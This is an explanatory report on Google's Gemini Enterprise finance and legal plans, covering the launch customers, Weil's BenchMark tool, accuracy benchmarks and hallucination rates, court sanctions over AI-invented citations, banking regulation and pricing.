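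Deutsche Bank may now be using Google's offering rather than only planning to. On 22 October, Graham (2026), in *Examining Google's jump into financial research with enterprise Gemini*, described Deutsche Bank and FactSet as using it to augment their own AI strategies. FactSet also sells its data through the plan, so "using" may cover more than employees asking the agent questions.

Deutsche Bank could produce the first useful measurement of the finance plan if it ran a careful trial. As with the bond pitches, it would have to count the time bankers spend checking drafts. If a client briefing that used to take three hours now takes 20 minutes of waiting and 70 minutes of checking, the saving is 50%. Counting only the agent's 20 minutes would put it at 89%. The bank would also need to choose at random which bankers got the agent first, because keen volunteers might be faster anyway, and to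 count the errors in briefings prepared with and without the agent.

### CME Group and five users of the general platform

CME Group runs exchanges where traders buy and sell futures, including bond futures like those in the earlier hedging example. In its release, Google quotes a Deutsche Bank board member but no one from CME, and doesn't say which CME staff use the finance plan or for what. CFOtech UK reports that Google said it had developed the plan with both institutions, so CME may also have helped design it, but Google calls only Deutsche Bank a design partner.

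CME has unusually strong ties to Google. In 2021, Google invested $1 billion in CME, and the two companies signed a ten-year agreement to move CME's trading systems to Google's cloud. CME may well find the plan useful, but its adoption is weak evidence that a bank without such ties would choose it.

In the same paragraph of the release, Google names BNY, Citi Wealth, Lloyds Banking Group, Macquarie Bank and Signal Iduna, but it describes them only as users of Gemini Enterprise, the general platform, and not of the finance plan. Signal Iduna is an insurer and Citi Wealth manages money for individuals, so neither is an obvious customer for a preview aimed at capital markets and corporate banking. The list shows that large financial institutions will buy Google's workplace AI, but it isn't evidence that any of these five has tried the Financial Research agent.

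### Weil's part in the legal plan

Weil, Gotshal & Manges, a New York firm with about 1,200 lawyers at the time of the launch, has given the fullest account of working with Google. Weil (2026) announced that it would deploy the legal plan and help shape it. Andrew Simon, the firm's chief AI and innovation officer, explained what this meant in an interview with Artificial Lawyer, *Google, Weil + Gemini Enterprise for Legal* (2026).

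Simon said Weil started by contributing NDA drafting and parallel research agents. NDA drafting became one of the plan's six advertised workflows. The agents would let a lawyer follow several lines of research on a topic at once, but Google didn't mention them in its launch release, and Simon wasn't sure whether the first version included them.

He called the plan "tremendously useful" to him, but didn't say how many Weil lawyers had used it or for what. His main argument was convenience. Weil's lawyers already used the specialist legal AI products Harvey and Legora, and one of their biggest complaints was not knowing which tool to open for which client. If Gemini can reach the other tools through connectors, the lawyers need only one or two places to work. This is a sensible reason to want the plan, but it doesn't depend on the quality of Google's own legal skills, since Weil could have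 got much of the benefit from the connectors alone.

The interviewer also suggested that the first applications seemed better suited to companies' legal departments than to big transactional firms, and Simon agreed. However, all four legal customers Google has named are law firms.

### BenchMark, Weil's tool for studying judges

On the day of the launch, Weil also introduced BenchMark, a tool that looks for patterns in a judge's public record. Simon said the idea came from a client with an important hearing before a judge who had been on the bench for 15 years. The client wanted to know how the judge had questioned lawyers and ruled on the same issues before.

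A run works roughly like this:

1. A lawyer enters the judge, the matter and the stage of the case, and uploads any supporting files.
2. She writes her questions, such as what evidence has persuaded this judge that a defendant intended to deceive investors.
3. BenchMark shows her the record it is about to analyse, and she can adjust it.
4. It splits the record into separate sessions with an AI model, because there is too much text for one. In Simon's demonstration, which used a fictitious judge, there were 87.
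5. It combines the findings, runs checks on them and writes a report with citations to the rulings and transcripts.

A typical run takes hours, and longer for a judge with a long record.

BenchMark has models from different families review each other's work because, according to Simon, a model checking itself tends to repeat its own mistakes. For example, if one model made 50 errors in a long report, a second copy of it might catch only 10 because it reasons the same way, while a different model might catch 40. These numbers are invented, and Weil hasn't published real ones. Simon said he believes the results are dependable because he knows how his team developed the tool, but that doesn't show how often it makes errors.

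Even a report with no errors could mislead by making chance look like a judge's tendency. If a judge were equally likely to grant or reject each motion of a certain kind, she would still reject at least 9 out of 12 about 7% of the time. A lawyer who asked about 30 such issues should expect to find about two patterns like this by chance. The lawyer would have to read the rulings to see whether the judge's reasons applied to the lawyer's own case.

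#### What BenchMark runs on

Weil didn't name BenchMark's underlying software in its release, but Simon said in the interview that the "backbone" is Gemini Enterprise and Google Cloud more broadly. The small, fast Gemini Flash models wrote parts of BenchMark's code, and various Gemini models analyse legal material at different points in a run, alongside models from other leading AI companies. Simon also said he had explained parts of the system at a conference held by Databricks, a data company, so it may include other suppliers' software too.

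BenchMark therefore runs on Google's general platform and cloud, not on the legal plan. Simon first said that the legal plan uses Google's models and that firms building on Google Cloud can bring in others, but he later praised the legal plan for letting BenchMark combine several models. His first explanation makes more sense, because BenchMark was already finished when Google launched the plan.

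Of the four law firms, Weil gives the clearest statement of real use, and it is about BenchMark, a tool built on Google's cloud. In the firm's round-up of press coverage, its head of securities litigation, Caroline Zalka, says the litigation department is using BenchMark "in cases throughout the firm". That is good evidence that lawyers can do serious work with the tool, but it doesn't show whether Google's skill for checking citations works.

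#### What Weil's closure means

Weil is closing, so it won't be able to report long-term results. Li (2026), in *Weil Gotshal partners vote to dissolve firm*, reports that 97% of its partners approved the closure in November, after nearly 50 partners had left during the year and taken an estimated $500 million or more in business with them. LawFuel's *Weil Built the AI But Its Partners Didn’t Stay to Use It* (2026) adds that AI didn't cause the closure.

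Both incoming leaders who praised the Google partnership in August are leaving for other firms. Ramona Nee is going to Kirkland & Ellis with 40 lawyers. Jonathon Soler is joining Gibson Dunn with a team of 120 spread across New York, Washington and London (Winter, 2026, *Gibson Dunn confirms Weil co-managing partner among 120-strong transatlantic funds lift*). They may recommend Google's plan to their new firms, but those firms will already have their own AI suppliers.

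BenchMark's future is uncertain. According to Business News This Week's *Weil Partnership Approves Liquidation Plan*, a three-member committee is selling the firm's assets while the firm's lawyers hand over client work. LawFuel reports that three AI start-ups are interested in the assets. Crosby has bid for the brand and internal data, Scissero wants the technology, and Vetta is looking at the precedents and playbooks. None has said whether its interest includes BenchMark.

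A buyer would get Weil's code but would need its own agreement with Google, because Weil only licensed Gemini. LawFuel may be too pessimistic in doubting that such a tool is worth much without the lawyers who knew how to use it. Judges' records are public, and Weil's development team was just three people plus Simon, who also writes some code, so another firm could probably adapt BenchMark or build something like it. That also means a buyer shouldn't pay very much for BenchMark.

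### Cleary Gottlieb, Freshfields and Williams & Connolly

Cleary Gottlieb (2026) announced a partnership with Google Cloud and said it expected to become more efficient, but it didn't describe any work its lawyers had done with the legal plan. In his statement, managing partner Jeff Karpf named Gemini Enterprise but not the legal plan. He told Reuters that the collaboration would let Cleary help create useful tools for law firms, according to the story carried by The Standard, *Google expands Gemini Enterprise AI platform for law firms, lawyers*.

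Cleary also works with Legora. Legal IT Professionals' *Cleary Gottlieb Announces Strategic Partnership with Legora* reports that the firm decided to introduce Legora's product to all its lawyers after a pilot in 2024. Karpf's predecessor began his statement about Legora by saying that Cleary "is committed to embedding AI into our workflows in strategic and competitive ways", and Karpf later used the same sentence about Google. The repetition suggests that neither statement reveals much about the product. Of the two announcements, only the Legora one mentions a completed pilot.

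Freshfields is the only one of the four to publish usage figures, but they are from April 2026, four months before the legal plan existed. Freshfields (2026) reported these numbers one year into its collaboration with Google:

| Product | People |
|---|---|
| AI tools built with Gemini models | More than 5,000 |
| Google Workspace, the office programs | More than 2,800 |
| NotebookLM Enterprise, for questioning a chosen set of documents | More than 2,100 "regularly" |

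Computer Weekly's *Global law firm Freshfields embarks on AI-led digital transformation with Google Cloud* put the firm's staff at 5,700 in 2025. If that number has stayed about the same, nearly nine in ten people there use a Gemini-based tool. Freshfields doesn't say how often someone has to open a tool to count as a user, and one of the tools is the firm's own general AI platform, which people might use for a quick translation. The NotebookLM figure, a little over a third of the staff, is probably a better guide to habitual use. None of the figures measures whether the work was faster or better.

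Freshfields built many of its Gemini-based tools itself. It planned to use Gemini in Dynamic Due Diligence, its tool for reviewing documents before a deal (Freshfields, 2025), and had done so by April 2026. Weil also used Google's cloud mostly as a base for its own products, at least in the work it has described. A smaller firm with no developers would rely most on the legal plan's ready-made skills, and it can't learn much about those from either firm.

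Freshfields hasn't committed exclusively to Google. In 2025 its managing partner, Alan Mason, said the firm was focused on "the right tool for the right client". In his statement for the August launch, he described the legal plan as an opportunity and didn't mention any use of it.

Williams & Connolly, a litigation firm in Washington, has published the least. Its chairman, Joe Petrosinelli, said in Google's release that the firm was thrilled to be an early adopter and looked forward to "integrating Google's technology". He didn't say whether the firm used another AI supplier at the time.

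### What Google means by "launch customers"

Google Cloud (2026) calls the four law firms "launch customers" in its release and says their early adoption "highlights the immediate practical value" of the plan. Google described the firms' role more modestly elsewhere. Kurian wrote in his blog post that Google had developed the plan "alongside industry leaders" and was working closely with the firms. Google told Reuters that the firms were among a group "collaborating" on it.

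A firm can be both a customer and a collaborator, so these descriptions don't conflict, but a buyer should weigh them differently. A customer that renews a paid contract has shown that it thinks the product is worth the money. A collaborator gets early access, attention from Google's engineers and a share of the publicity, and may be happy with the arrangement even if the product isn't much use yet. Simon, for instance, said that working with Google's engineers had been valuable in itself. None of the four firms has said whether it pays for the legal plan.

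The claim of "immediate practical value" is stronger than the firms' own statements. Cleary wrote about efficiencies it could unlock, Freshfields about an opportunity, and Williams & Connolly about what it looked forward to. Nee's statement for Weil comes closest. She said the collaboration had produced technology that "helps us continue to deliver" good service, but she gave no example. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise for Legal* (2026), a page of launch announcements, features releases from Cleary and Weil but not from Freshfields or Williams & Connolly.

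## Errors and who is responsible for them

Nobody outside Google seems to have tested either plan. ComplexDiscovery based its criticism of the legal plan on the launch documents and didn't run the product. Google gives no accuracy figures on its pages for the two plans.

The closest evidence comes from tests of AI models on similar work. These tests show which tasks models still get wrong and how much checking a careful bank or law firm should expect to do, but they can't show how accurate Google's plans are.

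### Tests of financial analysis

The closest test to the Financial Research agent's work is Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026). Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, collected 927 questions at the level of a second- or third-year investment banking analyst, and scores models on 450 that it keeps private. Each model has two hours per question and six tools, including a search of company filings and a calculator. Three AI models grade each answer against a list of checks, and an answer that fails any check marked as a "dealbreaker" scores zero.

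In June 2026, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash came first in Vals AI's test of finance tasks with 57.9%, a score that includes partial credit. When Vals AI counted only answers that passed every check, no model reached 46%. The best models scored above 70% on summarising filings and extracting figures from them, but no more than 23% on building financial models or comparing past acquisitions, which take many linked steps.

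These scores are older than Gemini 4, so current models may well do better. The test also has no category for hedging bonds or identifying a company's owners, two of the jobs Google advertises.

Some of the lost marks are debatable. One question was whether the health insurer Centene had to pay rebates to policyholders in 2020 or 2025, and the expected answer was no for both years. A sample answer was no for the company as a whole but yes for some of its health plans, citing $87.5 million of rebates in Missouri. That answer lost marks for both years, though a banker who wanted to know whether policyholders got money back might have preferred it.

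Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026), from the finance AI company Rogo and from OpenAI, built BigFinanceBench, a test that grades both the method and the result. Answers to its 928 tasks earn points for choosing the right source, period, accounting definition and assumptions. A bank could grade Google's agent the same way, because the agent states its method with each report.

### Tests of legal work

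The most relevant test for legal research is Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), because the agents it tests search CourtListener, which the legal plan also connects to. They can also search the web. Practising lawyers wrote the questions and listed what a correct answer to each must contain, about nine items on average.

In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led Vals AI's ranking, with 55.3% of its answers completely correct. It earned 90.6% of the available points, so most of its failures were good answers missing one or two required elements. Vals AI ranks models by completely correct answers because a partly correct answer can be more dangerous than an obviously wrong one. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the highest-placed Google model, and its share of completely correct answers ranged from 14% in family law to 50% in health law.

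The strict scores may be slightly too harsh, because if an answer has to pass nine checks, one grading mistake is enough to fail it. An AI model does the grading here too. It agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 87.4% of the time, compared with 83.4% for the average human reviewer.

Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) tests agents on drafting and document work. It uses 120 private tasks from Harvey, a legal AI company whose product is one of the legal plan's connectors. The agent gets a set of files and no internet access, and has to produce finished work, such as a report on which contracts a takeover would affect.

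Gemini 4 Argon ranked first of 44 models in November. It met 96.3% of the criteria but completed only 27.1% of the tasks, because a task counts as complete only if the work meets every criterion. A lawyer could probably fix many of the incomplete drafts in a few minutes, once she had found what was missing.

Google's cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 12.1%, less than half as many. This matters for both plans because they use model routing. ComplexDiscovery argues that a control that picks the cheaper model affects quality as well as cost, and advises buyers to ask which routing decisions they can see and override. A cheaper model isn't always worse, though. Gemini 3.5 Flash led the finance test and cost less to run than the Claude models just behind it.

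Vals AI doesn't give a lawyers' score for either of these legal tests, so it's hard to know how bad 27% or 55% is. Vals AI's older study, *VLAIR*, compared ChatGPT and three legal AI products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with a group of lawyers on 200 US research questions. The AI products matched or beat the lawyers on accuracy, according to LegalTech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025).

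Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the study left out the largest suppliers and ran its tests in July 2025. The study is still a useful reminder that agents make mistakes, but so do the lawyers who would otherwise do the work.

### How often Gemini 4 guesses

A model that doesn't know something can admit it or guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) measures this with factual questions on business, law and other fields. Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, calls the result the hallucination rate:

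hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined)

In autumn 2026 Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate of any model, 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon was next with 11%. Both did much better than Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, which had a rate of 88% on an earlier version of the test, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro Boast Best-in-Class Multimodal Reasoning*. The two versions have different questions, but that can hardly explain a gap this large.

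Carbon's 11% is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, not among all its answers. Its net score, correct answers minus wrong ones, was 54. Together the two figures imply that it got about 59 of every 100 questions right and 5 wrong, and declined or only partly answered the rest.

The models answered the 3,000 questions without any tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Google's planned agent can look things up, so the model's stored knowledge matters less. Whether the model acknowledges missing information still matters when a search finds nothing, as might happen with the rate sensitivity of a privately placed bond. Argon's 4% is a good sign for such cases, if the plan uses Argon.

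None of the tests reproduces the conditions in Google's product:

| Test | What the model could use | What Google's plans change |
|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent v2 | Public filings, web search, share prices, a calculator | Licensed data, the bank's own files, finance skills |
| Legal Research Bench | CourtListener and the web | The firm's own files, legal skills, other connectors |
| HLAB-Vals-1.1 | The files supplied, with general skills for Word, Excel and PowerPoint | Playbooks, legal skills, live connections to document systems |
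| AA-Omniscience | Nothing | Answers grounded in retrieved sources |

Most of these changes should help. Better data makes it easier to find the right figure, and a good skill can include a step the agent would otherwise miss. But connectors can also bring in outdated drafts and duplicate files, which the tidy document sets used in tests may not include. A firm can only find out which effect is larger by testing the plan on its own past work.

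### Why small error rates matter

Suppose a credit report has 20 figures. Each has a 98% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one figure doesn't make a mistake in another more likely. The chance that the whole report is right is:

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

So about one report in three would contain at least one wrong figure. For 95% of reports to be completely right, each figure would need to be right about 99.7% of the time.

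Review helps a great deal. If an analyst checks all 20 figures and catches nine out of ten errors, each figure is 99.8% likely to be right, and the whole report is 96% likely to be. If she hurries and catches only half, the figure for the whole report falls to 82%.

Real errors aren't fully independent. In the legal research test, Claude Opus 5 earned 90.6% of the points on questions with about nine required items. If its mistakes had been independent, it would have got roughly 40% of answers completely right, but it got 55%. The comparison is rough, because some items carry more points than others, but it suggests errors tend to come in groups. For example, an agent that misunderstands the question will probably get several items wrong.

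When errors are grouped, more reports are perfect, but the flawed ones contain more errors. In the extreme case, the agent would get all 20 figures right 98% of the time and all 20 wrong 2% of the time, perhaps because it had opened the accounts of a company with a similar name. A reviewer could catch that by checking any one figure against the right company's accounts. Scattered errors are harder to catch because the reviewer has to check every figure.

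### What grounding removes and what it leaves

Grounding works best at preventing fabrication. An agent that has to retrieve an opinion before citing it is much less likely to cite a case that no court decided, and a simple program can check that each citation exists in the database. Grounding also lets the agent use information newer than its training data.

On the legal plan's page, Google Cloud calls a hallucinated fact or incorrect citation "a critical risk" and says grounding and citations "mitigate" it. That is a fairer claim than the one on the finance page, where Google Cloud uses the word "prevented".

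Models can make things up even when given the source documents. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* uses Harvey's tasks but also checks the finished work against the source documents. A task scores zero if the work contains a material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance.

OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 had the best overall score, 20.8%, and about one material hallucination in every 33 tasks. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria, slightly more than Astra's 94.4%, but averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task. A lawyer who judged the two models' drafts by how thoroughly they covered the issues might have picked Meta's. No Gemini 4 model is among the top 15 entries, either because the Gemini 4 models scored lower or because Artificial Analysis hadn't tested them.

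Specialist legal databases don't eliminate errors on their own. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that retrieved real legal documents before answering, and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of responses. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a real source that didn't support it. The tools are now old, so these percentages are probably too high for current products, but the second kind of error can be easy to miss because the link leads to a real case.

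Judges often set out the losing side's argument before rejecting it. If an agent quotes that passage as the court's decision, the lawyer will notice the error only by reading a few paragraphs further, because the case is real, the quotation is accurate and the link opens the right page.

The agent may rely on a decision that is still in the database but that a later court has overruled. US litigators usually check for this with a citator, a service whose editors track how later courts have treated each case. ComplexDiscovery points out that none of the legal plan's named case-law connectors is a citator of this kind. CourtListener can show which later cases cite a decision, but the agent then has to read them and work out whether any overruled it.

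Models seem to handle questions about whether a rule is still valid about as well as other questions. Across all the models that Vals AI tested, 27.3% of answers to these questions were completely right, compared with 28.4% overall. When a question required the agent to reconcile different courts or legal regimes, only 20.7% of answers were completely right, and every model did worse on these questions than on the rest. A lawyer with limited time should therefore spend more of it on issues where courts disagree.

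The agent can find a correct figure and still use it wrongly. Say a bank is considering a loan to a manufacturer with $600 million of debt, and the agent finds an operating profit of $150 million in the manufacturer's latest filing. It reports that the debt is four times profit, which looks risky. But the filing covers only six months. If the second half is similar, annual profit is about $300 million and the debt is only twice that. The bank might refuse a good loan even though both figures are correct and both citations work.

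### What lawyers owe the court and the client

In US federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure makes a lawyer responsible for the court papers she signs. Her signature certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports her legal claims. Under the American Bar Association's 2024 opinion on generative AI, lawyers who use these tools keep their ordinary duties, including competence, confidentiality, supervision and honesty to the court. Each state sets its own binding rules, which differ in detail.

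National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark case in which the defendant's lawyer filed a brief citing 60 cases, 14 of which didn't exist. When the judge demanded an explanation, he sent one that contained another false citation. He then filed a proposed reply with another invented case. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against the client because of the lawyer's conduct. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

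The lawyer had put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. The judge said she didn't oppose AI in legal research and writing, but held that even if she believed his whole explanation, he had still broken Rule 11 by submitting cases he hadn't read.

A working version of Google's citation verification skill should have caught the 14 invented cases the lawyer cited, but running it wouldn't have met his duty to read the cases himself.

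Other courts have been imposing penalties too:

- A Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings. It fined him and referred him to the state bar, according to Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*.
- In Massachusetts, a federal judge refused on 10 November 2026 to withdraw sanctions against a California lawyer, who had to pay the other side's legal fees and leave the case (Muyskens (2026), in *Atty Can't Duck Sanctions Over Alleged AI Fake Citations*).
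- An Ontario lawyer has to pay the province's legal regulator C$31,150 in costs. An expert told Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) that this was the highest such figure from any Canadian court or tribunal.

These cases show that the penalty for filing invented citations can be much larger than a small fine and can fall on the client. They include only the citations that somebody caught, so they can't be used to estimate how often lawyers file invented ones.

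In a New York case described in Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026), a lawyer let others use his court login to file papers he hadn't written, reviewed or authorized. One paper still contained an AI tool's note introducing "a revised and more coherent version of the text". The magistrate judge treated the note as evidence that the lawyer had abandoned duties he couldn't delegate. A lawyer who gave an AI agent her court login and let it file by itself would have the same problem.

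A Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over a brief with invented authorities, but fined only two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, who was local counsel, took responsibility even though he had received the brief at the last minute. He seems to have avoided a fine because he had so little time, but the judge still found that he had broken the rules. A firm that plans only a "rapid" confirmation of an agent's work could face the same finding.

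A lawyer must also make reasonable efforts to keep client information confidential. Under the bar association's opinion, she needs the client's informed consent before putting it into a tool that learns from what users enter, and a standard clause in the engagement letter isn't enough. Google's promise not to train on customer data removes one large obstacle, but she still has to understand where else the information goes, including to partners' agents and into logs.

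### When a lawyer approves a wrong redaction

ComplexDiscovery objects that Google doesn't say in its launch materials who is professionally responsible if a lawyer confirms a wrong redaction in the motion-to-seal workflow. Google could be clearer, but it can't decide who is responsible, and US court rules already largely settle the question.

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 5.2 requires filers to hide most of a social security number or bank account number, among other details. Under the official notes to the rule, the lawyer and the party making the filing are responsible for redacting, and the court clerk doesn't have to check. The rule makes no exception for software, so if the agent misses an account number and the lawyer approves the document, she is responsible for the mistake.

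The consequences of a missed redaction depend on what became public. If the agent redacted a client's secret price in the body of a contract but missed it in a footnote, the lawyer would need to immediately ask the court to seal the document, tell the client, and find out who had already downloaded it. If the price was the other side's secret and a court order protected it, she might also have violated that order. The client could sue the firm for negligence, and the bar could investigate whether her precautions were reasonable.

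The agent's log could help her if it shows that she spent an hour on the document and corrected 12 of the agent's proposals, or hurt her if it shows that she approved 300 redactions in four minutes. The sanctions cases so far mostly concern invented citations, so it's hard to predict how a court would treat an honest mistake in redaction. A court would probably be more sympathetic to a single footnote missed after a careful review than to repeated false citations, but the price would no longer be secret.

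### What banks owe their regulators

A bank has no equivalent of the lawyer's signature on every document, but like the lawyer, it is responsible for the decisions it makes using analysis bought from Google.

#### Model risk and outside suppliers in the United States

In 2011 guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7, US banking regulators asked banks to test a model before relying on it, have people independent of its developers challenge it, and keep monitoring its results. The guidance covered models that banks buy as well as those they build. Regulators can revise it, and newer versions may treat generative AI separately, so a bank has to check which version its supervisor applies now.

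The Financial Research agent would be hard to validate in this way. Google hasn't disclosed its underlying model or how it calculates confidence scores, so the bank's reviewers can't examine either. They can still test the agent's outputs, for example by giving it 200 old credit files and comparing its answers with what the analysts found.

The regulators' 2023 guidance on third-party relationships, which covers suppliers more generally, says that using an outside company doesn't reduce a bank's responsibility to operate safely and follow the law. If the agent misses a client's owner, the bank has failed to identify its customer, whatever Google's citations show.

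#### Keeping records

Financial firms have to keep many of their records for years. The usual periods are:

| Record | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Business communications about securities | At least 3 years, for brokers and dealers | 5 years for communications about client orders, or up to 7 if the regulator asks |
| Checks on a customer's identity and owners | 5 years after the account closes | 5 years after the relationship ends |

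Google's 60-day log is far too short for either kind of record. The bank has to decide which outputs to keep, because not every question to the agent creates a record that the law protects. A trader who asks what "duration" means probably hasn't created one, but a report that supports a customer check probably belongs in the file.

#### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and most other financial firms in the EU since 17 January 2025. Unlike the US guidance, it is binding law. It covers firms' dependence on technology suppliers and would apply to Deutsche Bank's use of Google's agent.

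Under DORA, a bank remains fully responsible for meeting its legal duties when it uses an outside technology service. It must keep a register of its technology contracts, and each contract must state where the supplier will process data and what level of service it will provide. The bank also needs rights to inspect the supplier and a tested plan for leaving if the service supports a "critical or important function", meaning one whose failure would seriously harm the bank's business or its compliance with the law.

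The bank would have to decide whether an agent is critical. One that drafts pitches probably would not be, because bankers could write them themselves if it failed, but one that the onboarding system calls for every new corporate client might be. The bank's decision could change as more of its software came to depend on the agent.

European supervisors can also examine some suppliers directly. In November 2025 they included Google Cloud's European business in their first list of critical technology providers. This lets them examine Google more closely, but the bank keeps all of its duties.

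DORA mainly covers outages, security breaches and dependence on a few suppliers. Banks must give first notice of a major technology incident within 24 hours of discovering it. A wrong hedge from a system that is working normally usually wouldn't count as such an incident. A bank could therefore comply with DORA and still make a bad loan on the agent's advice, so it needs separate checks on accuracy.

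### Google's terms for preview products

A bank or law firm that loses money through an agent's error might hope to recover it from Google. Google Cloud's general terms for previews, as they stood in 2025, gave it little chance:

- Google provided previews "as is", without any warranty.
- It could change, suspend or withdraw them without notice.
- Its service guarantees and promises to cover customers' legal claims didn't apply.
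- Its liability was limited to $25,000, or to the limit in the customer's main contract if that was lower.

If a preview agent's mistake cost a bank $1 million, the bank could recover at most 2.5% of its loss, and only if it had a valid claim.

Under the same terms, customers were not supposed to use previews for personal data, or other data subject to legal or regulatory requirements, unless Google's documentation or a written notice allowed it. That would rule out much of what the two plans are for, including ownership checks and replies to personal-data requests. Google has made exceptions for some AI previews and presumably intends one here. Neither plan's product page mentions an exception, so customers should get one in writing.

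Google also warned in its general terms for generative AI that the output might be inaccurate, and that it hadn't designed the services to meet customers' regulatory or legal obligations. Warnings like this are common in software contracts. But Google advertises the finance agent as a way to "ensure regulatory compliance", and a bank that relied on the advertisement could find that the contract contradicted it.

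A large customer may have negotiated better terms. Different parts of one task can also fall under different terms. For instance, the connector to a firm's document system is generally available, while the skill that uses it may still be in preview. If the result is wrong, the firm may have to work out which part failed before it knows what Google owes it.

The preview terms are a particular problem for banks in the EU. DORA requires technology contracts to describe the level of service and, for critical functions, to set precise performance targets. A product offered "as is", with no service guarantee, doesn't fit that requirement well. A bank could sensibly test the finance plan on old files or invented clients during the preview, and wait for general availability or a special agreement with Google before using it to onboard real clients.

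## Price and competing products

More than three months after the launch, neither plan has a public price. Google Cloud asks visitors to the finance plan's page to contact a specialist, and it lists no price on the legal plan's page either. The Next Web calls this standard for business software but unhelpful, because the cost per person determines whether a mid-sized firm can adopt the plans as the launch customers did.

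A customer can still estimate parts of the bill:

| Cost | What is known |
|---|---|
| Gemini Enterprise seats | From $21 or $30 per user a month, depending on the edition |
| The finance or legal plan | No public price |
| Market data and specialist software | The customer pays each supplier, on that supplier's terms |
| Setup | Google's engineers configure the finance plan's connectors, for no stated price |
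| Use beyond a seat's allowance | Charged by the token, at the price of the model used |

Google could charge for the plans per seat, include them in certain editions or bill by use. It tells existing Gemini customers that adding the legal plan is an "expansion" of what they have, which is consistent with all three pricing methods.

### What the editions cost

*Google Targets AI Sticker Shock* (Gonzales, 2026) gives Google's advertised price for the Standard and Plus editions as "starting at" $30 per user a month, but the two probably don't cost the same. In a price list for British public bodies dated 30 January, Google Cloud (2026) charged $35 for Standard and $60 for Plus, with no volume discount.

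| Edition | Advertised price | British public-sector price | Storage per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | From $21 | $25 | 25 GiB |
| Standard | From $30 | $35 | 30 GiB |
| Plus | From $30, shared with Standard | $60 | 75 GiB |
| Pay-as-you-go | No seat fee | Not listed | $5 per GiB a month |

The $21 figure comes from *Gemini Enterprise Pricing in 2026*, a software vendor's blog post, so it is less certain than the other figures. A firm with 100 lawyers would pay $36,000 a year at $30 a seat per month, or $72,000 a year for Plus at the British price.

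Google Cloud allows each Standard user 160 questions to the assistant and three Deep Research reports a day, and each Plus user 200 questions and ten reports. Colleagues on the same edition share their allowances, so a heavy user can use what the others don't.

A seat's daily allowance of Deep Research reports can matter more than its price. Suppose ten bankers on Standard want 60 reports a day, but their seats cover only 30. If the other 30 cost about $2 each, the middle of the range given earlier for the standard agent, the bank would pay an extra $1,260 in a month with 21 working days. Moving all ten bankers to Plus would cover 100 reports a day and cost only $250 more a month at the British prices.

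Google's table of allowances doesn't include the Financial Research agent, so a bank can't tell whether the agent's reports would count toward the Deep Research allowance, cost extra by the token or be included in the finance plan.

### Paying by use

Customers on the pay-as-you-go edition pay for tokens, computing and storage instead of seats. Any customer with an invoiced Google Cloud account has been able to subscribe since 10 September.

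Gonzales estimated the token charges for 100 active users who send 500 million tokens a month and get back 50 million. With the cheap Gemini 3.7 Flash model, they would pay about $563, compared with $3,000 for 100 seats. But the result depends heavily on the model. At the prices in Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, the same use would cost:

| Model | Price per million tokens, in / out | Monthly token charge |
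|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 / $2.50 | $275 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, until 31 December | $0.75 / $3.75 | $563 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 1 January | $1.50 / $7.50 | $1,125 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4 / $20 | $3,000 |

Using Argon eliminates the saving over seats, even before computing and storage costs are included. A bank or law firm that wants the strongest model for most of its work may therefore be better off buying seats. Firms that need their data processed in a particular region also pay 10% more per token for most of these models.

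Administrators can set a monthly spending cap and choose whether work stops when it is reached. Gonzales advises testing what happens at the cap and deciding which work can safely pause. A market summary could wait until morning, unlike a brief due at midnight. Google also plans discounts of up to 50% for jobs that can run at quiet times, which would suit overnight due diligence reports.

### How model routing saves money

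Google advertises "smart model routing" for both plans, and its token prices show how much a customer could save by sending routine work to cheaper models.

Suppose a legal department checks 10,000 contracts a month. For each one, the model reads 50,000 tokens and writes 5,000. The cost per contract would be:

Gemini 4 Argon: (50,000 × $4 + 5,000 × $20) ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.30

Gemini 3.8 Flash: (50,000 × $0.75 + 5,000 × $3.75) ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ $0.056

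Using Argon for all the contracts would cost $3,000. Routing 80% of them to Flash would reduce the total to $1,050, a saving of 65%. The saving would fall to 50% in January, when the introductory price for Flash ends. Google also charges for the tokens a model uses while reasoning, so a hard contract could cost several times as much as an easy one of the same length.

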